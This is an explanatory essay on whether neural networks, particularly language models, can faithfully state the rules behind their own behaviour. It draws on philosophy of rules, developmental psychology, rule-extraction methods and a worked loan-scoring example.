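# Can deep networks state the rules behind their own behaviour, and what do they still lack?

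## What would it mean for a network to state its own rules?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. A trained network can recognise faces, translate, play Go or write software, although no programmer wrote rules for these tasks. People have skills like this too. Most English speakers put "big" before "red" and "red" before "wooden", but could not state the general order. However, people can often work out a rule they have been following, say it aloud, and take responsibility for following it from then on. Putting into words a rule that one already follows is called explicitation. Whether a network can do this with what it has learned is mostly a question about language models, because their output is words. It also combines several questions that are easy to confuse.

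### How a network learns

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a "deep" network has many layers. Training starts from more or less random weights. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired answer, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction before going on to the next example. If training goes well, the network also gives good answers on examples that were not used in training.

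This procedure does not produce a written rule. Gillies (2024), in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, illustrates the scale with the image-recognition network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in a 2012 competition, which started the current wave of deep learning. It had 650,000 units and 60 million weights, and training took five to six days on 1.2 million images. Gillies points out that a high school student could understand the mathematics of a single unit. A person cannot understand the whole network because it has so many units, and reading all 60 million weights would not show them what it classifies as a teapot.

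A language model is a network trained to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). To write a paragraph, the model predicts a word, the program adds it to the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text. If the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", that answer comes from its weights. As Budding explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), such a network has no store of written rules or facts to look up.

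After this first training, developers usually train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in AI capabilities to techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including refinement for specific tasks. Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, or it can leave them all fixed and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The usual kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), works on the tables of weights inside the layers. To a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, and trains only the 65,536 numbers in those two. Researchers who study self-description can use an adapter to train a known habit into a model, ask the model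 about it, then detach the adapter and ask again.

### Conforming to a rule, knowing it tacitly, representing it

Whether a network can state its rule depends on the sense in which it has one. The weakest sense is conformity, which means that the network's outputs match those the rule would give, whatever happens inside it. Budding's example is a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. If every cat in the pictures has pointy ears and slitted pupils, and every dog has floppy ears and round pupils, the network conforms equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils might show which of the two rules still fits, but that rule would describe only the outputs, not anything inside the network that produces them.

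Explicit representation is the strongest sense. Older, symbolic AI systems such as Cyc stored rules and statements, which the program retrieved and used. Such a program answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because it stores a statement that Paris is the capital, and in at least some systems, an observer with access to the code can read that statement. A rule is explicit in this sense only if the system uses it to produce its behaviour. Putting a rule into words is not enough, because a language model might print a fluent sentence about how it decides without using that sentence to decide.

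In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed something in between, which he called tacit knowledge. A system knows a rule tacitly when one internal structure causes all the transitions from input to output that the rule covers. Budding explains the idea with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". Two different machines could get every sentence about the Eiffel Tower right. One has memorised each sentence on a separate path. The other sends all the Eiffel Tower sentences through a common component that leads to "Paris", and has a different component for the Brandenburg Gate. Only the second machine has tacit knowledge. The two may look the same from outside, but an experimenter can tell them apart by damaging a part, since damage to a common component changes all the Eiffel Tower answers together, while damage to a memorised path changes only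 one. This also gives Budding a reply to W. V. Quine, who had asked how anyone could pick out the one rule that guides a speaker from the many that fit the speaker's behaviour.

Davies set out conditions for tacit knowledge. Inputs and outputs must have meanings ("semantic description"), and each meaningful pattern in them must have a common cause ("causal systematicity"). Inputs that share a meaning must also share a physical property that directs them to the common cause. He called this "syntactic structure", though it doesn't refer to grammar. He thought that neural networks failed this last condition because they spread a word over many units, in a pattern that changes with the context. "Coffee" in "a cup of coffee" and "coffee" in "drinking coffee" therefore have no single pattern in common. Budding replies that language models meet a looser version of the condition. Their embedding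 layer turns words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and this similarity can direct inputs to the common cause even when they don't share an identical property.

The evidence for a common cause comes from a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues overwrote a single association in a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave the new answer to paraphrases that the edit had not targeted, while its answers about unrelated things mostly stayed the same, which is the pattern a common cause would produce. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and that seems right. Some paraphrases did not get the new answer, and some unrelated answers changed. When Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, edits at other places in the model did about as well, which casts doubt on whether the method finds where a fact is stored. The location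 of a tower is also a very simple fact, and a disposition such as a tendency to give cautious advice may not depend on any single component.

Still, if a network had tacit knowledge, there would be something definite for a self-report (any statement that a system makes about its own behaviour, dispositions or internal states) to describe correctly, though having that knowledge would not by itself produce the report. According to Budding, finding out what a network tacitly knows takes an outside observer, special tools and a good deal of interpretation.

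### Know-how and know-that

Philosophers were discussing skills that people cannot put into words long before deep networks existed. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) distinguished know-how, which people show by doing something well whether or not they can say how, from know-that, the knowledge of facts. He was attacking the view that an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers some truth and then applies it. He imagines a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all and can recite them, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to use it. A further maxim about when to use maxims would not help, because he would need to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. A clever cook, on the other hand, may never have considered a general statement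 about cooking.

Some philosophers think that know-how is knowledge of facts after all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* collects their replies to the regress argument. The argument seems to depend on the premise that nobody can use a piece of knowledge without first contemplating it, but Carl Ginet pointed out that people leaving a room automatically use their knowledge that the knob opens the door. Another objection to their view is that a non-swimmer can watch a swimmer and learn, truly, "that is a way in which I could swim", yet would still drown. Defenders answer that she knows the right fact but not under the practical guise in which swimmers know it. Critics find the practical guise obscure, or suspect that it is know-how under another name. This report doesn't need to settle the dispute, because both sides accept that a person can perform well without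 formulating any rules.

Ryle's account of where stated rules come from applies more directly to networks. He says people extract rules from an existing practice, as Izaak Walton did for fishing, Mrs Beeton for cookery and Aristotle for reasoning. Extracting them is a separate skill, because advising people how to behave requires the ability to abstract, to express and to impress, as well as knowing how to behave. If Ryle is right, good performance is no evidence that a network can describe what it does, and a network that describes its behaviour poorly may still be following a rule.

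Gillies applies the distinction to deep learning and concludes that deep networks do have know-how, since they translate text and classify images, and success at the task is the only test of know-how. But they do not in general provide what Gillies calls knowledge with a rationale. A judge, by contrast, must give reasons along with the verdict, and someone may challenge those reasons before an appeal court. Gillies bases the claim that networks lack a rationale on people's inability to understand them, so the claim would be weaker if a network could correctly state its own rule, though such a statement could go wrong in more than one way.

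### Faithful, grounded, binding

A self-report is *faithful* if it matches what the system does, including in cases that were not used to produce the report. It is *grounded* if it is caused by the internal state or process it describes, which experimenters can test by altering that state or process and checking whether the report changes too. A confabulation is a sincere-sounding explanation that comes from some process other than the one it claims to describe, though it can still be accurate by luck. A stated rule is *binding* if stating it commits the system to following it. If the system later breaks the rule, that counts as a mistake, and the system has to change its behaviour or withdraw the rule.

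A rule can bind a speaker who doesn't always comply with it. Ryle admits to persuading himself to smoke less while he is filling and lighting his pipe. The resolution still binds him, so lighting the pipe is a lapse. Wilfrid Sellars draws a related distinction between merely conforming to a rule and obeying it. Ryle also noticed that people tend to use the imperative when they draw rules out of a practice, and that nobody can affirm or deny a recipe. This is in tension with faithfulness, because a mismatch between rule and conduct is a fault in the rule if we take it as a description, but a fault in the conduct if we take it as a commitment.

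### A worked example: the loan network

Suppose that a bank screens loan applicants with a very small network. It takes an applicant's income and debt, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

and approves the application if the score is positive. A clerk who has watched it for some time proposes a rule: approve if income exceeds debt.

We can measure how well the clerk's rule matches the network by assuming that applicants are spread evenly over a unit square, with income along the bottom and debt up the side. The network approves whenever debt is less than two thirds of income, which is a triangle of area ½ × 1 × ⅔ = ⅓. The clerk's rule is to approve whenever debt is less than income, which is a triangle of area ½. The smaller triangle lies inside the larger one, so the rule and the network differ only in the area between them, which is ½ − ⅓ = 1/6 of the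 square. They agree on the other 5/6, or about 83% of applicants.

That figure flatters the rule, as a comparison with some rivals makes clear.

| Rule | Share of applicants approved | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0 | 2/3 |
| Approve if income exceeds debt | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Approve if income exceeds 3 × debt | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Approve if income exceeds 1.5 × debt | 1/3 | all cases |

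Rejecting everyone, a policy that ignores income and debt, agrees with the network on 67% of cases. A far stricter rule than the clerk's agrees with the network on 83% of cases, exactly as the clerk's does, although the two rules contradict each other on a third of all applicants. Neither rule correctly describes how the network works. The clerk's rule lets one extra unit of income make up for one extra unit of debt, but the network requires one and a half. An applicant with a debt of 0.4 who relied on the rule and raised her income to 0.5 would score 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the network would reject her.

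The 83% agreement also depends on the even spread. If every applicant's debt were between two thirds of their income and all of it, agreement would drop to zero, even though the network and the rule would be the same. So a faithful report has to hold on cases beyond those that produced it.

An analyst could open the network, read off the 2 and the 3, and write down "approve if income exceeds one and a half times debt". This rule matches the network's decision for every possible applicant. Researchers have done something similar with larger networks. In the early 1990s Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, extracted rules from networks trained on problems in molecular biology. The rules came close to the networks' own accuracy, which is a looser standard than matching their decisions case by case. Thrun developed another method for extracting if-then rules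 and tried it on a robot arm. In all these cases a person with a tool produced the rule. The loan network produced only scores, so the analyst's rule is not a self-report, even though it is exact.

Having the program print the analyst's sentence under every decision would not help, because the sentence would have no connection with the weights. If the weight on debt changed from 3 to 4, the network would require an income of more than twice the debt, but the printed sentence would still give one and a half times. It would still agree with 11 decisions in 12 on evenly spread cases. An engineer could instead add a component that divides the debt weight by the income weight and prints the result. After the same change, this component would print 2 instead of 1.5, so its report would be faithful and grounded. Grounding alone is not enough, since a component that printed half the true ratio would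 also change with the weights but would always be wrong. Nobody has built a read-out of this kind into a language model for everything it learns, and whether ordinary training produces one has to be tested by experiment.

Even the engineer's read-out would not bind the network. Suppose the bank prints the clerk's rule in a leaflet, and the network then rejects an applicant who qualifies under that rule, with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5. If she complains, the bank will have to grant the loan or withdraw the leaflet, because it has publicly committed itself to the rule. The network will go on computing 2 × income − 3 × debt, and nothing in it marks her rejection as a mistake.

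## Why was this long thought to be beyond neural networks?

People supplied all the rules for the loan network. Before language models, there were serious arguments that networks could not supply such rules themselves. Some psychologists thought networks lacked a stage of learning that children go through, and some philosophers thought a skilled performer, human or artificial, no longer has any rule to state.

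### What children do after they succeed

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that children keep working on a skill after they have mastered it. One of her main examples is a study she ran with Inhelder in Geneva in the 1970s, *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*. They asked 44 children between about four and a half and nine and a half to balance blocks across a metal bar one centimetre wide. Some blocks balanced at the middle, some were visibly heavier at one end, and others had metal hidden inside one end, so they looked as if they would balance at the middle but did not.

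*Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivism* (Thomas and Johnson, 2025) summarises how children of different ages tried to balance blocks on a bar. Four- and five-year-olds did it by feel, moving the block over the bar, letting go and catching it until it stayed up. Six- and seven-year-olds often made more errors than the younger children because they believed that things balance at their geometric centre and kept starting from the middle. Eight- and nine-year-olds paused to consider the weight first, and some could explain that a block is sometimes equally heavy on both sides and sometimes heavier on one.

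A child with a theory treats the same event differently from a child without one. If a weighted block balances off-centre, that is a success for a child who only wants it to stay up, but a counterexample for a child who believes that blocks balance at their centre. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder planned their second round of interviews, held a year later with 23 of the children, around this difference.

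Karmiloff-Smith called the process behind the change representational redescription. The mind recodes knowledge that is embedded in a skill, so that the rest of the mind can use it. In 1986 she set out four levels. At the implicit level, I, the knowledge exists only as a procedure, which the child can carry out but cannot break into parts. The four-year-old feeling for the balance point is at this level. At the next level, E-i, the child has recoded part of the procedure in a simpler and more general form, such as the belief about the centre. This belief leaves out most of what the younger child could do by feel, and the child applies it to every block, even those it does not fit. The child acts on it but need not be aware of it. At E-ii the child has conscious access to the knowledge, and at E-iii the child can also put it into words.

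Her evidence that these are separate steps came largely from how French-speaking children use articles and possessives, the equivalents of "a", "the" and "my". Children began to choose the right word between the ages of four and five. They started to stop and correct themselves mid-sentence only later, and could explain their choice later still. One child aged eight years and four months had said "the book", and explained that there was only one book among the things on show.

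Drawing shows more clearly how someone can have a procedure without being able to take it apart. Karmiloff-Smith asked eight children aged four to six to draw a man with two heads, expecting them to fail. Seven drew the second head and then laboriously gave each head its own body, arms and legs. They could repeat the whole routine but could not easily change a step in the middle of it.

McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, identifies two assumptions in the theory. Redescription happens again for each new skill instead of arriving at a fixed age, and success rather than failure triggers it. The second assumption is a problem for neural networks because error drives ordinary training, so training changes almost nothing once a network's answers are right.

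### "In the system" but not "to the system"

McClelland had built a small network that learned to predict which side of a balance scale would go down. Like children, it first relied on the number of weights on each side and only later took their distance from the middle into account. After he presented it at Oxford in 1987, Karmiloff-Smith told him that he had dealt with the implicit part of the problem but left out the redescription, which she considered more important.

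She developed the criticism with the philosopher Andy Clark in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993). They argued that a network's learning ends where a child's redescription begins. What the network has learned is "knowledge in the system, but it is not yet knowledge to the system", a phrase quoted in Dennett's *Learning & Labeling* (1993). Their reason was that training adjusts the same weights for many examples, which mixes each thing the network learns with everything else. This helps the network to generalise, but it also makes it practically impossible for the network to use one piece of its knowledge apart from the rest. A network trained on a task with several steps may not even have separate steps to describe. Abrahamsen's *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* (1993) explains that it may give the right result without passing through anything that corresponds to them.

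Clark and Karmiloff-Smith left open the possibility that networks could do better. They reviewed the more inventive designs of the time and judged, for instance, that recurrent networks, which carry a summary of earlier inputs forward to the next one, were still at level I. They then proposed copying a trained network and "skeletonizing" the copy, using Mozer and Smolensky's method of measuring how much each unit matters and deleting the least relevant ones. The original would keep the full skill, and the leaner copy would be easier for other processes to work with.

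Abrahamsen thought this was the most original idea in their paper, but she doubted it would be enough. Deleting units makes a network smaller, but there is no obvious reason why it should also separate steps that training has run together. She also questioned whether children need new representations. A girl who has learned to draw a person already has the ideas of an arm and a leg. To draw a person with a leg missing, she may only need a new process that uses those ideas to find the right place in her drawing routine. Nobody had built either version, so there was no way to tell from the evidence which was right.

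Clark and Karmiloff-Smith also asked whether it would be enough to attach a mechanism that generates verbal labels for what the network implicitly knows. They thought that theories starting from public language had the order backwards, because language is one product of a deeper ability to redescribe, which some animals without language may share. Dennett suspected that the ability to redescribe instead grows out of learning a language. A toddler whose mother says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" may repeat the words near the stove with little idea of what they mean. Dennett suggested that this half-understood commentary comes first, and that the words gradually become labels the child can store, compare and think about later. He offered this as speculation and allowed that the full story was probably more complicated. The disagreement matters more now than it did in 1993, because language models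 learn from other people's words from the start. If Clark and Karmiloff-Smith were right, fluency alone would not give these models access to their own skills.

### Smolensky's two processors

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) explained the gap between skill and rules by dividing the mind's work between two processors. The conscious rule interpreter follows instructions one at a time, as a beginner in physics works through a textbook method. The intuitive processor does nearly everything else, including perception, fluent speech, practised movement and the expert physicist's sense of the answer. Researchers in symbolic AI had assumed that the intuitive processor also follows rules, but unconsciously, and that these rules use the same concepts as the conscious ones.

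Smolensky rejected this and proposed that the intuitive processor is a network that spreads each concept over many units. Each unit takes part in many concepts and stands for something finer-grained than any word's meaning. One model of the English past tense, for example, represented the verb "go" as a large pattern over features of neighbouring speech sounds. If he is right, any description of the intuitive processor in the concepts that people consciously use will be incomplete, informal or somewhat inaccurate. Smolensky compared the relation between such descriptions and the network to that between classical and quantum mechanics.

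This limits what a self-report could achieve, but perhaps not by much. Classical mechanics is also an approximation, and engineers rely on it to build bridges. Some networks do have exact rules in ordinary words, as the loan network did because its two inputs were quantities with names. For large networks, researchers have to find out case by case how good an approximation is available.

Smolensky's account of what rules are for is more useful here. He pointed out that many people can access knowledge stated as rules and check whether someone has applied it correctly, and that even a person with hardly any experience of the subject can use it. Science needs these properties because it is a shared activity, and so do a country's laws and an organisation's procedures. An expert's intuition, by contrast, belongs to one person, is not fully reliable, and takes long experience to acquire. On this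 view, people write rules to pass knowledge to each other, so it is a mistake to look for a rulebook inside the expert.

Smolensky also predicted that language would eventually let networks use rules. A network that could process sentences could store a rule such as "if this condition holds, do that" as a pattern of activity. When the condition came up, the network's memory would fill in the rest of the pattern, and its language abilities would interpret the instruction and carry it out. This would create a new situation, which would call up another rule. Each time the network followed a rule, ordinary learning would strengthen a direct connection from situation to action, until the network produced the answer before retrieving any rule. Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, used this to explain why experts stop being aware of rules. He supposed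 that people are conscious only of patterns that stay stable for about a tenth of a second, which a rule must do while someone is following it, and that practised performance involves no such pattern.

In 1988 nobody could build a network with enough language to do this, as Smolensky acknowledged. His proposal describes how a rule in words becomes a skill, but it explains little about how a network could put a skill it already has into words.

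### Do the expert's rules still exist?

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, thought that there might be no rules behind expert behaviour to state. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) describes a beginner at chess who follows strict rules about features such as control of the centre and the balance of material. With experience, the player starts to notice things that depend on context, such as a weakness on the king's side. Later still, the player sees within seconds whether the position calls for attack or defence. For a master, the right move comes to mind without deliberation. The Dreyfuses saw no reason to think that the beginner's rules, or any others, play a part in the master's choice. A master can recall the old rules and act on them, but will then play haltingly, as beginners do.

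This is the reverse of Karmiloff-Smith's sequence, in which the child starts with a skill and ends with a statement. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because chess players usually begin with lessons and nobody teaches a four-year-old to balance blocks. But if the Dreyfuses are right, experts' self-reports may be unreliable, because an expert asked for a rule when none is at work will most naturally give one left over from training. That rule might sound right and even match many of the expert's decisions, but it would not be based on the process that now produces them.

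Their evidence was that experts are fast and rarely aware of following a theory, and that programs built from experts' stated rules performed worse than the experts. They added that networks already behaved somewhat intelligently, although nobody could interpret the networks' computations as applying a theory. They admitted that this did not prove the hidden-rules view wrong. The evidence also leaves room for tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, since a common internal cause can work quickly and without its owner's awareness.

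The Dreyfuses retell a story, which they call a legend, that counts against them here. In the story, the army trained a network to tell photographs of woods with tanks from photographs of woods without them. The network did well on unseen photographs from the same two sets but failed on new ones. Someone eventually noticed that the tank photographs had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one. The Dreyfuses used the story to show that a network may not share people's sense of which cases are alike. But the network's rule, that sunny photographs contain tanks, fits into a few words. If the network could have reported it, nobody would have had to discover it by accident.

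In *Rules* (2015), the philosopher Paul Churchland extended the case against rules to morality, where many people assume that rules are essential. He argued that chimpanzees, wolves and lions live by social norms and enforce them without a language in which to state rules. He described a relative, Aunt Betty, who lost all use of language after a stroke. She could still drive, shop and cook, and she comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. He also recalled a congressman who defended displaying the Ten Commandments in a courthouse on the grounds that they are the foundation of morality, but who could list only three when a television host asked him to.

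Churchland proposes instead that moral knowledge consists of trained connections in the brain, which match a new situation to a familiar type. A child who sees a classmate slip a banana out of someone else's lunch bag recognises a theft at once and protests. Looking up a rule would take too long, just as a basketball player who had memorised 10,000 rules would lose the ball before finding the right one.

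The speed argument works against rules that someone has to look up, but not against tacit rules, which are part of the mechanism that produces behaviour. Aunt Betty's moral skill survived her loss of language, but she had acquired it over a lifetime of talking to people, so her case does not show that anyone could acquire it without words. Churchland's examples are also mostly about what people do on the spot. When the child's accusation turns out to be wrong because the banana belonged to the classmate all along, the children will probably argue about whose it was and what is fair, and stated rules then become useful again.

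### People cannot always state what they have learned

Arthur Reber's experiments, which began in the 1960s, suggest that people can't always report what they have learned, so a network's inability to do so doesn't necessarily set it apart from them. Reber used artificial grammars, which are small sets of rules for generating strings of letters. After studying some of the strings, people could judge whether new strings followed the rules better than chance, and Reber concluded in 1967 that they had learned the rules implicitly.

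Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues ran a more recent version with 56 people and four grammars, reported in *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019). The two simplest grammars worked like a map of one-way streets. To make a correct string, the researchers started at a fixed point, chose a street at random, wrote down its letter, and continued until they reached an exit. An incorrect string had one letter wrong. Participants saw a string, pressed a key for "correct" or "wrong", and then saw it turn green or red. The researchers did not tell them that there were rules. Each person did this 480 times, then answered a questionnaire and tried to state any rules they had noticed.

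Participants learned to do better than chance with all four grammars. None of the 30 people who worked on the two simple ones could report any part of the rules. In the other two grammars, the second half of a string was a coded copy of the first half, either in the same order or in reverse. Some participants worked this out, and those who did not still learned the task.

Reber's critics have suggested instead that participants may never learn the grammar, only fragments of it, such as pairs or triplets of letters that often occur together. Someone who relies on familiar pairs will do better than chance but will fail when a psychologist asks for the grammar, because they are not using it. In the experiment by Alamia and colleagues, participants did better once they had a printed diagram of the rules, which suggests that what they had learned on their own fell short of the full grammar. A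 network may also follow a different rule from the one the experimenter used to make the training examples, so a fair test has to compare the network's report with the rule it really follows.

### Rules from an outside program

Some rule-extraction programs use only a network's inputs and outputs, not its weights. One is TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed in the mid-1990s. It runs cases through the network and uses the resulting classifications to build a decision tree, a flow chart of tests that leads to a classification. The loan network is small enough that we can work through the procedure by hand, again with applicants spread evenly over all incomes and debts.

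TREPAN starts with a tree that has no tests and gives every applicant the same decision. To choose that decision, it uses the network to classify the applicants on file. It ignores whether the classifications are correct, because the aim is to copy the network, including its mistakes. The network rejects most of these applicants, so the tree rejects everyone, which is the policy that agreed with the network 67% of the time.

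The program then searches for the test that best separates the approvals from the rejections, which here is very close to "is the debt below 0.5?". The network approves 5 in 8 applicants with low debt and only 1 in 24 with high debt. The tree now approves everyone with low debt and rejects everyone with high debt, and its agreement with the network rises to 79%.

To decide which branch to improve next, TREPAN multiplies the share of applicants who reach a branch by the share of those applicants that the tree and the network classify differently. This gives ½ × 3/8 = 3/16 for low debt and ½ × 1/24 = 1/48 for high debt, so TREPAN works on the low-debt branch. In a larger tree, a branch might contain too few real applicants for a reliable choice. TREPAN then generates artificial applicants who pass every test leading to that branch and otherwise resemble the real ones, and uses the network to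 classify them too.

The best test in the low-debt branch is close to "is the income above 0.5?". With this test added, the tree's rule is to approve applicants with debt below 0.5 and income above 0.5, and reject all others. This rule agrees with the network on 87.5% of applicants, compared with 83% for the clerk's rule. TREPAN keeps adding tests until the verdicts in each branch are almost all the same or the tree reaches a size limit.

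The tree matches the network better than the clerk's rule does, but it misrepresents how the network works. The tree applies separate cut-offs to income and debt, while the network weighs one against the other. Someone with an income of 0.45 and a debt of 0.1 scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the network approves her, but the tree rejects her. Adding more cut-offs of this kind would let the tree follow the network's sloping boundary more closely, in smaller and smaller steps, but would also make the tree harder to read.

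Like the analyst's rule, the tree is not a self-report, however closely it matches the network, because a separate program produces it. TREPAN also uses only the network's answers, so it could not distinguish between two networks that gave the same answers for different reasons.

### Reasons in a human voice

In work that began to appear in 2017, Upol Ehsan and colleagues built a system that explained a game-playing program's moves in the way a person might, which decision trees do not do. The game was Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. The researchers asked people to say what they were thinking as they played, and matched each remark to the state of the game and the player's move. They then trained a network, of a kind common in machine translation at the time, to turn a state and a move into a remark. A separate agent learned to play by trial and error. When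 it moved, the researchers passed its situation and its move to the translation network, which produced the kind of reason a human player might have given.

Ehsan and colleagues called this rationalization, and said openly that the reasons did not have to reflect how the agent had decided. They wanted explanations that ordinary users would find quick and natural, which is a sensible aim for some purposes. But as self-reports, the explanations fail the test for grounding, because another agent that made the same move for a completely different reason would have been given the same explanation. In effect this was the label generator that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had asked about, except that the labels came from other players.

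### One network for the skill and the words

A language model differs from both systems because the same weights produce its behaviour and its sentences. Whatever leads the model to recommend a cautious investment might also affect what it writes when someone asks how cautious it is. This could not happen in the Frogger system, because the network that produced the words received only the agent's situation and move.

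Language has also given networks much of what Smolensky predicted. People routinely write a rule in a prompt and the model applies it, though by a different mechanism from the one he sketched. Current language models can also draw links between domains, whereas Thomas and Johnson remark that deep networks master single domains such as chess but cannot connect them. Their remark was fair for networks built for one task.

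Following a stated rule still differs from stating a rule that one already follows. McClelland describes networks by his former student Andrew Lampinen that come somewhat closer to the latter. A pattern of activity in one network sets the weights of another, so the pattern serves as a description of the second network's skill. With further training, the system learned to change a pattern for winning a game into one for losing it, and it could then do the same for games on which it had not practised the change. It could therefore operate on a skill as a whole, which the children who drew two complete men could not do. But Lampinen had set up the redescription himself. McClelland argued in 2021 that Karmiloff-Smith's children redescribe their skills on their own initiative, and that no existing network design had captured this.

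Later experiments on language models partly matched the order she described, in which a skill comes before the ability to report on it accurately. The shared weights make an accurate report possible but do not guarantee it. A language model has been trained on a vast number of people's explanations of their own choices, far more than Ehsan's players supplied, and can produce a plausible reason from those alone. The same network could produce a decision and a made-up explanation of it by separate paths.

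## Why might stating a rule require a community?

A made-up explanation of one's behaviour fails because it is inaccurate. Some philosophers think that even a person who describes their own behaviour perfectly has not stated a rule if nobody could hold them to it. Their argument begins with a puzzle about how anyone learns a language.

### Sellars's regress

Sellars's *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) argues that learning a language can't simply mean learning to obey rules. To obey a rule, in the full sense, a person has to understand it and act on it. A rule for using the word "red" is a sentence about the word and the conditions for using it, so a child who learned "red" by obeying this rule would already need a language in which to understand the sentence. If she had learned that language by obeying rules too, she would have needed another language for those rules, and so on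 without end, so nobody could learn a first language this way.

Ryle's chess player already understood the maxims he could not apply. Sellars's regress arises earlier, before the learner can understand any maxim at all.

One way to stop it is to require only that the child conform to the rules, whether or not she has ever heard of them, but then the rules would have no part in explaining why people speak as they do. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity, and a parrot that happens to squawk "red" whenever it sees a tomato conforms, for a while, to the rule for "red". If speaking a language were only conformity of this kind, the match between the rules and what people say might be a coincidence.

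Sellars avoided the problem by noticing that behaviour can occur because of a pattern that nobody producing it intends. His example was honeybees, whose dances direct other bees to food. A bee doesn't plan its dance, but the steps are not accidental, since natural selection favoured bees that danced this way. He called such behaviour pattern-governed. In a 1974 definition quoted in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, the behaviour shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce it and extinguished the tendency to depart from it.

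With language, other people do the selecting. Parents are pleased when a child says "red" while looking at a tomato and correct her when she says it while looking at a cucumber. They know the rule and act on it, but she doesn't have to. Sellars later explained this by distinguishing rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to chime on the quarter hour, and although the clock can't obey that rule, its owner can act on it by having the clock repaired. Similarly, children ought to call red things red, so their parents ought to teach them to. In time the child learns enough language to understand the rule herself, correct her own speech and teach somebody else.

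The regress stops because the learner needs no earlier language, and the learner's behaviour matches the rule because the trainers had the rule in mind. Ordinary neural network training also selects a pattern that the network does not intend, so the notion fits networks well, at least until the child starts correcting others.

The account explains how a community passes on a language, since the trainers learned theirs from earlier trainers, but not how the first language came about. Gauker (2025) also complains that Sellars explains an expression's meaning by the rule-governed moves and transitions it takes part in, without making clear what these moves and transitions are. Brandom's theory can be read as an attempt to clarify this.

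### One record, many rules

Trainers can only respond to a finite number of cases, and any finite set of cases fits many rules. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in his *Philosophical Investigations*, and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in 1982. In Kripke's example, someone who has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57, answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic tells her that this is a mistake because by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her earlier answers fit both operations. She might reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

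*Making it Implicit* (Hattiangadi, 2003) illustrates the regress with a colour example that goes back to Nelson Goodman. The rule for "green" might be to apply the word to green things, or to apply it to green things until tomorrow and to blue things after that. A further rule could settle which reading is right, but that rule would also need interpreting, so the regress would continue.

The problem applies even to the loan network, whose weights determine what it will do with every possible applicant but not what it *should* do. Suppose a faulty memory chip changes the weight on debt from 3 to 4. The network now has a new disposition, which it follows without fail, and this is a malfunction only because the bank wanted it to compute something else. Kripke made the same point about calculating machines, arguing that whether one has broken down depends on what its designers intended. Finding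 a common cause inside a network, as Davies's tacit knowledge requires, might therefore show which rule guides its behaviour without showing when that behaviour is wrong.

People's dispositions raise the same difficulty. Someone who tends to forget to carry a digit when she is tired has a stable disposition to give certain wrong answers. If her dispositions determined what she meant by "plus", those answers would be correct for some odd operation. Robert Brandom, the philosopher who has done most to develop Sellars's ideas, rejects dispositional theories because they imply that whatever a person is disposed to do is right. Hattiangadi thinks he is too quick to dismiss such theories.

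So an account of rules faces a dilemma. If a speaker needs an explicit rule for everything she does, the regress follows. If her rule is just the regularity in her behaviour, her behaviour fits too many regularities, and none of them makes any action a mistake. Brandom calls this second difficulty gerrymandering, after redrawing electoral districts to get a desired result, because someone can always redraw the pattern to include whatever she does next.

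### Keeping score

Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that people treat one another's actions as right or wrong before anyone can say what the rule is, so the rule is at first implicit in this practice. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, explains that the practice needs both someone who acts and someone who assesses the action, and that the assessor can also be wrong. Wittgenstein had argued that nobody can follow a rule privately, because thinking one was following it would then be the same as following it. A second person can notice when someone only thinks they are following the rule.

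On this account, each participant in a conversation keeps score of what everyone is committed to and entitled to. Brandom calls these commitments and entitlements deontic statuses. Someone who says that the curtains are red becomes committed to their being coloured and to their not being blue, even if neither has crossed her mind. She is entitled to the claim if she has good enough reasons for it, though in practice people grant one another much of this entitlement until someone has grounds to object. By asserting something, she offers it as a reason that others may use and takes on the responsibility of defending it if they challenge her.

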